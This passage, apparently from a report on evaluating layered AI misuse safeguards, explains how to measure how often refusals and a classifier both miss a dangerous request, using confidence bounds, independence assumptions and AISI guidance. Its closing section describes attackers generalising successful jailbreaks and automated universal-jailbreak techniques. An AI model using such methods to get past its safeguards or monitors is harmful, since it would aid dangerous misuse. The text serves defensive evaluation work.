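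Grading mistakes can hide attacks that both safeguards missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader classified 167 of those as successful attacks. Treating every refusal to judge as a harmless response would have overstated how well the safeguards worked. A person who doesn't know which safeguard produced each answer should check a sample, including some that the grader classified without difficulty.

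Test cases can also give away the answer. Many of the dangerous actions in Yang's data came with a written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that hinted at the danger. In the main test, Yang hid the descriptions from the judges. A DeepSeek judge missed seven dangerous actions in the least familiar set without the descriptions and none when it could read them. A developer who left such hints in would overestimate how well a judge covers the gaps in the rules.

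### How many cases a claim needs

Finding no joint misses doesn't mean that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper limit at 95% confidence ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no joint miss | Upper limit on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
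| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In one of Yang's three sets of actions, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both the rules and any of the judges. With so few dangerous actions, the true joint miss rate for the rules and any one judge could still be as high as 2.3%.

To support a claim that at most one case in 10,000 gets past both safeguards, a developer needs to test about 30,000 representative cases without both safeguards missing the same one. If they both miss one case, the upper limit on the joint miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases tested, and the developer needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

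The cases also have to differ from one another. A developer could turn 100 requests into 30,000 by rewording each one 300 times, but if all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the test counts as only 100 cases and supports a limit of 3%.

Measuring conditional miss rates still requires a large sample. Suppose the developer hopes to show a combined miss rate of one in 10,000 by showing that A misses 1% of cases and B misses at most 1% of those. Showing this for B requires about 300 cases that A misses and B stops. Since A misses only one case in 100, finding 300 takes about 30,000 cases. The method does save work, because B only has to process the 300.

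A grader that misses some attacks raises the limit further. If it detects only 70% of successful attacks, finding none in 129 cases supports a limit of 3.3% instead of 2.3%.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. That is an average of one failure in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure, or about 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

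Redundancy seems to let engineers show that a system rarely fails by measuring only the much higher failure rates of its separate programs. Suppose three programs vote on every decision, each fails once in a million runs, and the system fails when at least two fail together. If their failures are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour.

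Without independence, the chance of failure in that hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. To narrow the range, the engineers would have to measure how often two programs fail together. Such joint failures must be very rare in a system that almost never fails, so measuring them takes about as long as testing the whole system.

A long test without a joint failure can also give false confidence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

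Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove an assumption of independence but can't confirm it for extremely reliable software. They also rule out more complicated models of joint failure, because engineers could check those models only on less reliable programs and would have to assume that the models still held for more reliable ones.

AI safeguards are easier to test in one respect, because a company can send requests to a classifier much faster than its users do. It may well be able to test tens of thousands of cases. But to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, it would need three billion different, realistic dangerous requests, all reliably graded, and no company is likely to have that.

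A developer can still make useful claims that don't depend on independence. For the 6,000 requests in the example, the options are:

| Basis for the claim | Joint miss rate | Does it assume independence? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier, as the stronger layer | At most 1.2% | No |
| The 18 joint misses | At most 0.44% | No |
| The product of the two miss rates | About 0.1% | Yes |

The first two figures are upper limits at 95% confidence, so they are a little higher than the rates in the test. The limit based on the stronger layer is useful when a developer has tested that layer thoroughly but hasn't measured the overlap. It holds only if the other layer doesn't interfere, for instance by making requests harder for the classifier to recognise when it rewrites them. The test has already shown that the product, the most attractive figure, is too low.

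### What official guidance asks for

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps. A developer should state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards it plans to use, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants outside organisations to gather or assess some of the evidence and sees value in publishing the final justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* includes a template for developers to fill in.

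These steps are a good framework, but they don't establish whether safeguards compensate for each other. AISI accepts tests of individual safeguards or of all of them together, so a developer could provide only individual results and never learn how often all its safeguards miss the same attack. The guidance also doesn't cover security against model theft, which needs a separate assessment.

In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that leading AI companies use internally, and in October it set out the technical practices it thinks these companies most urgently need. It has also released a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, which could help a developer concentrate on the few cases that get past the first layer. However, a developer who stops testing as soon as the results look good can't use the 3/n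 limit, because it assumes that the number of cases didn't depend on the results.

International guidance is at an earlier stage. According to AISI (2026), an international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice document around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must include safety margins when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they should update their safety frameworks after incidents or significant changes to a model. The company in the example has very little margin, since its upper limit is 0.44% and its target is 0.5%.

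A developer should repeat the test after any change to the model, the classifier, the policy or the settings. If the policy changes, the developer also has to relabel the test cases, because some that used to be harmless may now count as harmful. The developer should record which version of each model handled every case. When a provider switched Yang to an older version of Opus, the switch affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the least familiar set but only 32% in the most familiar one, so it could have distorted a comparison between the two.

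As with the beta factor, improving one layer can make an old claim about the other false. If further training cut the number of dangerous requests that the model answers from 600 to 300, but the same 18 still got past the classifier, the classifier would miss 6% of them instead of 3%. It would then fall short of the 95% target, although the system would be as safe as before. A developer should therefore report the joint miss rate alongside the conditional one.

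### A model argument

The company in the example could base its case on the claim that when untrained members of the public ask for dangerous biological help through the chat service, fewer than one request in 200 gets past the safeguards.

1. In a test of 6,000 separately written requests, the model answered 600, and the classifier missed 18 of those. With 95% confidence, at most 0.44% of such requests get past both.
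2. Outside testers sent the same requests to the complete service, with its normal settings, and got a similar result. Without the classifier, 10% got through. Without the refusals, 1% did.
3. The service shuts down automatically if either layer stops working, and outside experts have checked the shared policy for missing harms.
4. Staff platforms, vetted customers and theft of the weights each have a separate safety argument.
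5. The company repeats the test whenever it changes the model, the classifier or the policy.

The most serious objection is that attackers don't choose their requests at random. Someone who works out what the 18 successful requests have in common could write every request that way, and nearly all might get through. This is realistic, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

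To answer the objection, the company would need skilled testers who know how both layers work. They should start from the 18 successful requests, use both automated attacks and their own ideas, and keep trying longer than an untrained attacker probably would. Even if 20 testers all failed, up to 14% of equally skilled attackers might still succeed, by the same statistics as for joint misses.

The company would therefore also have to show that it can find and fix a new jailbreak before anyone has time to do serious harm with it. It could ask one team to use a new jailbreak on the live service, without warning the staff who monitor it, and measure how long those staff take to respond. A response within five days would be strong evidence of protection against plans that need several weeks of help from the model, but not against faster ones.
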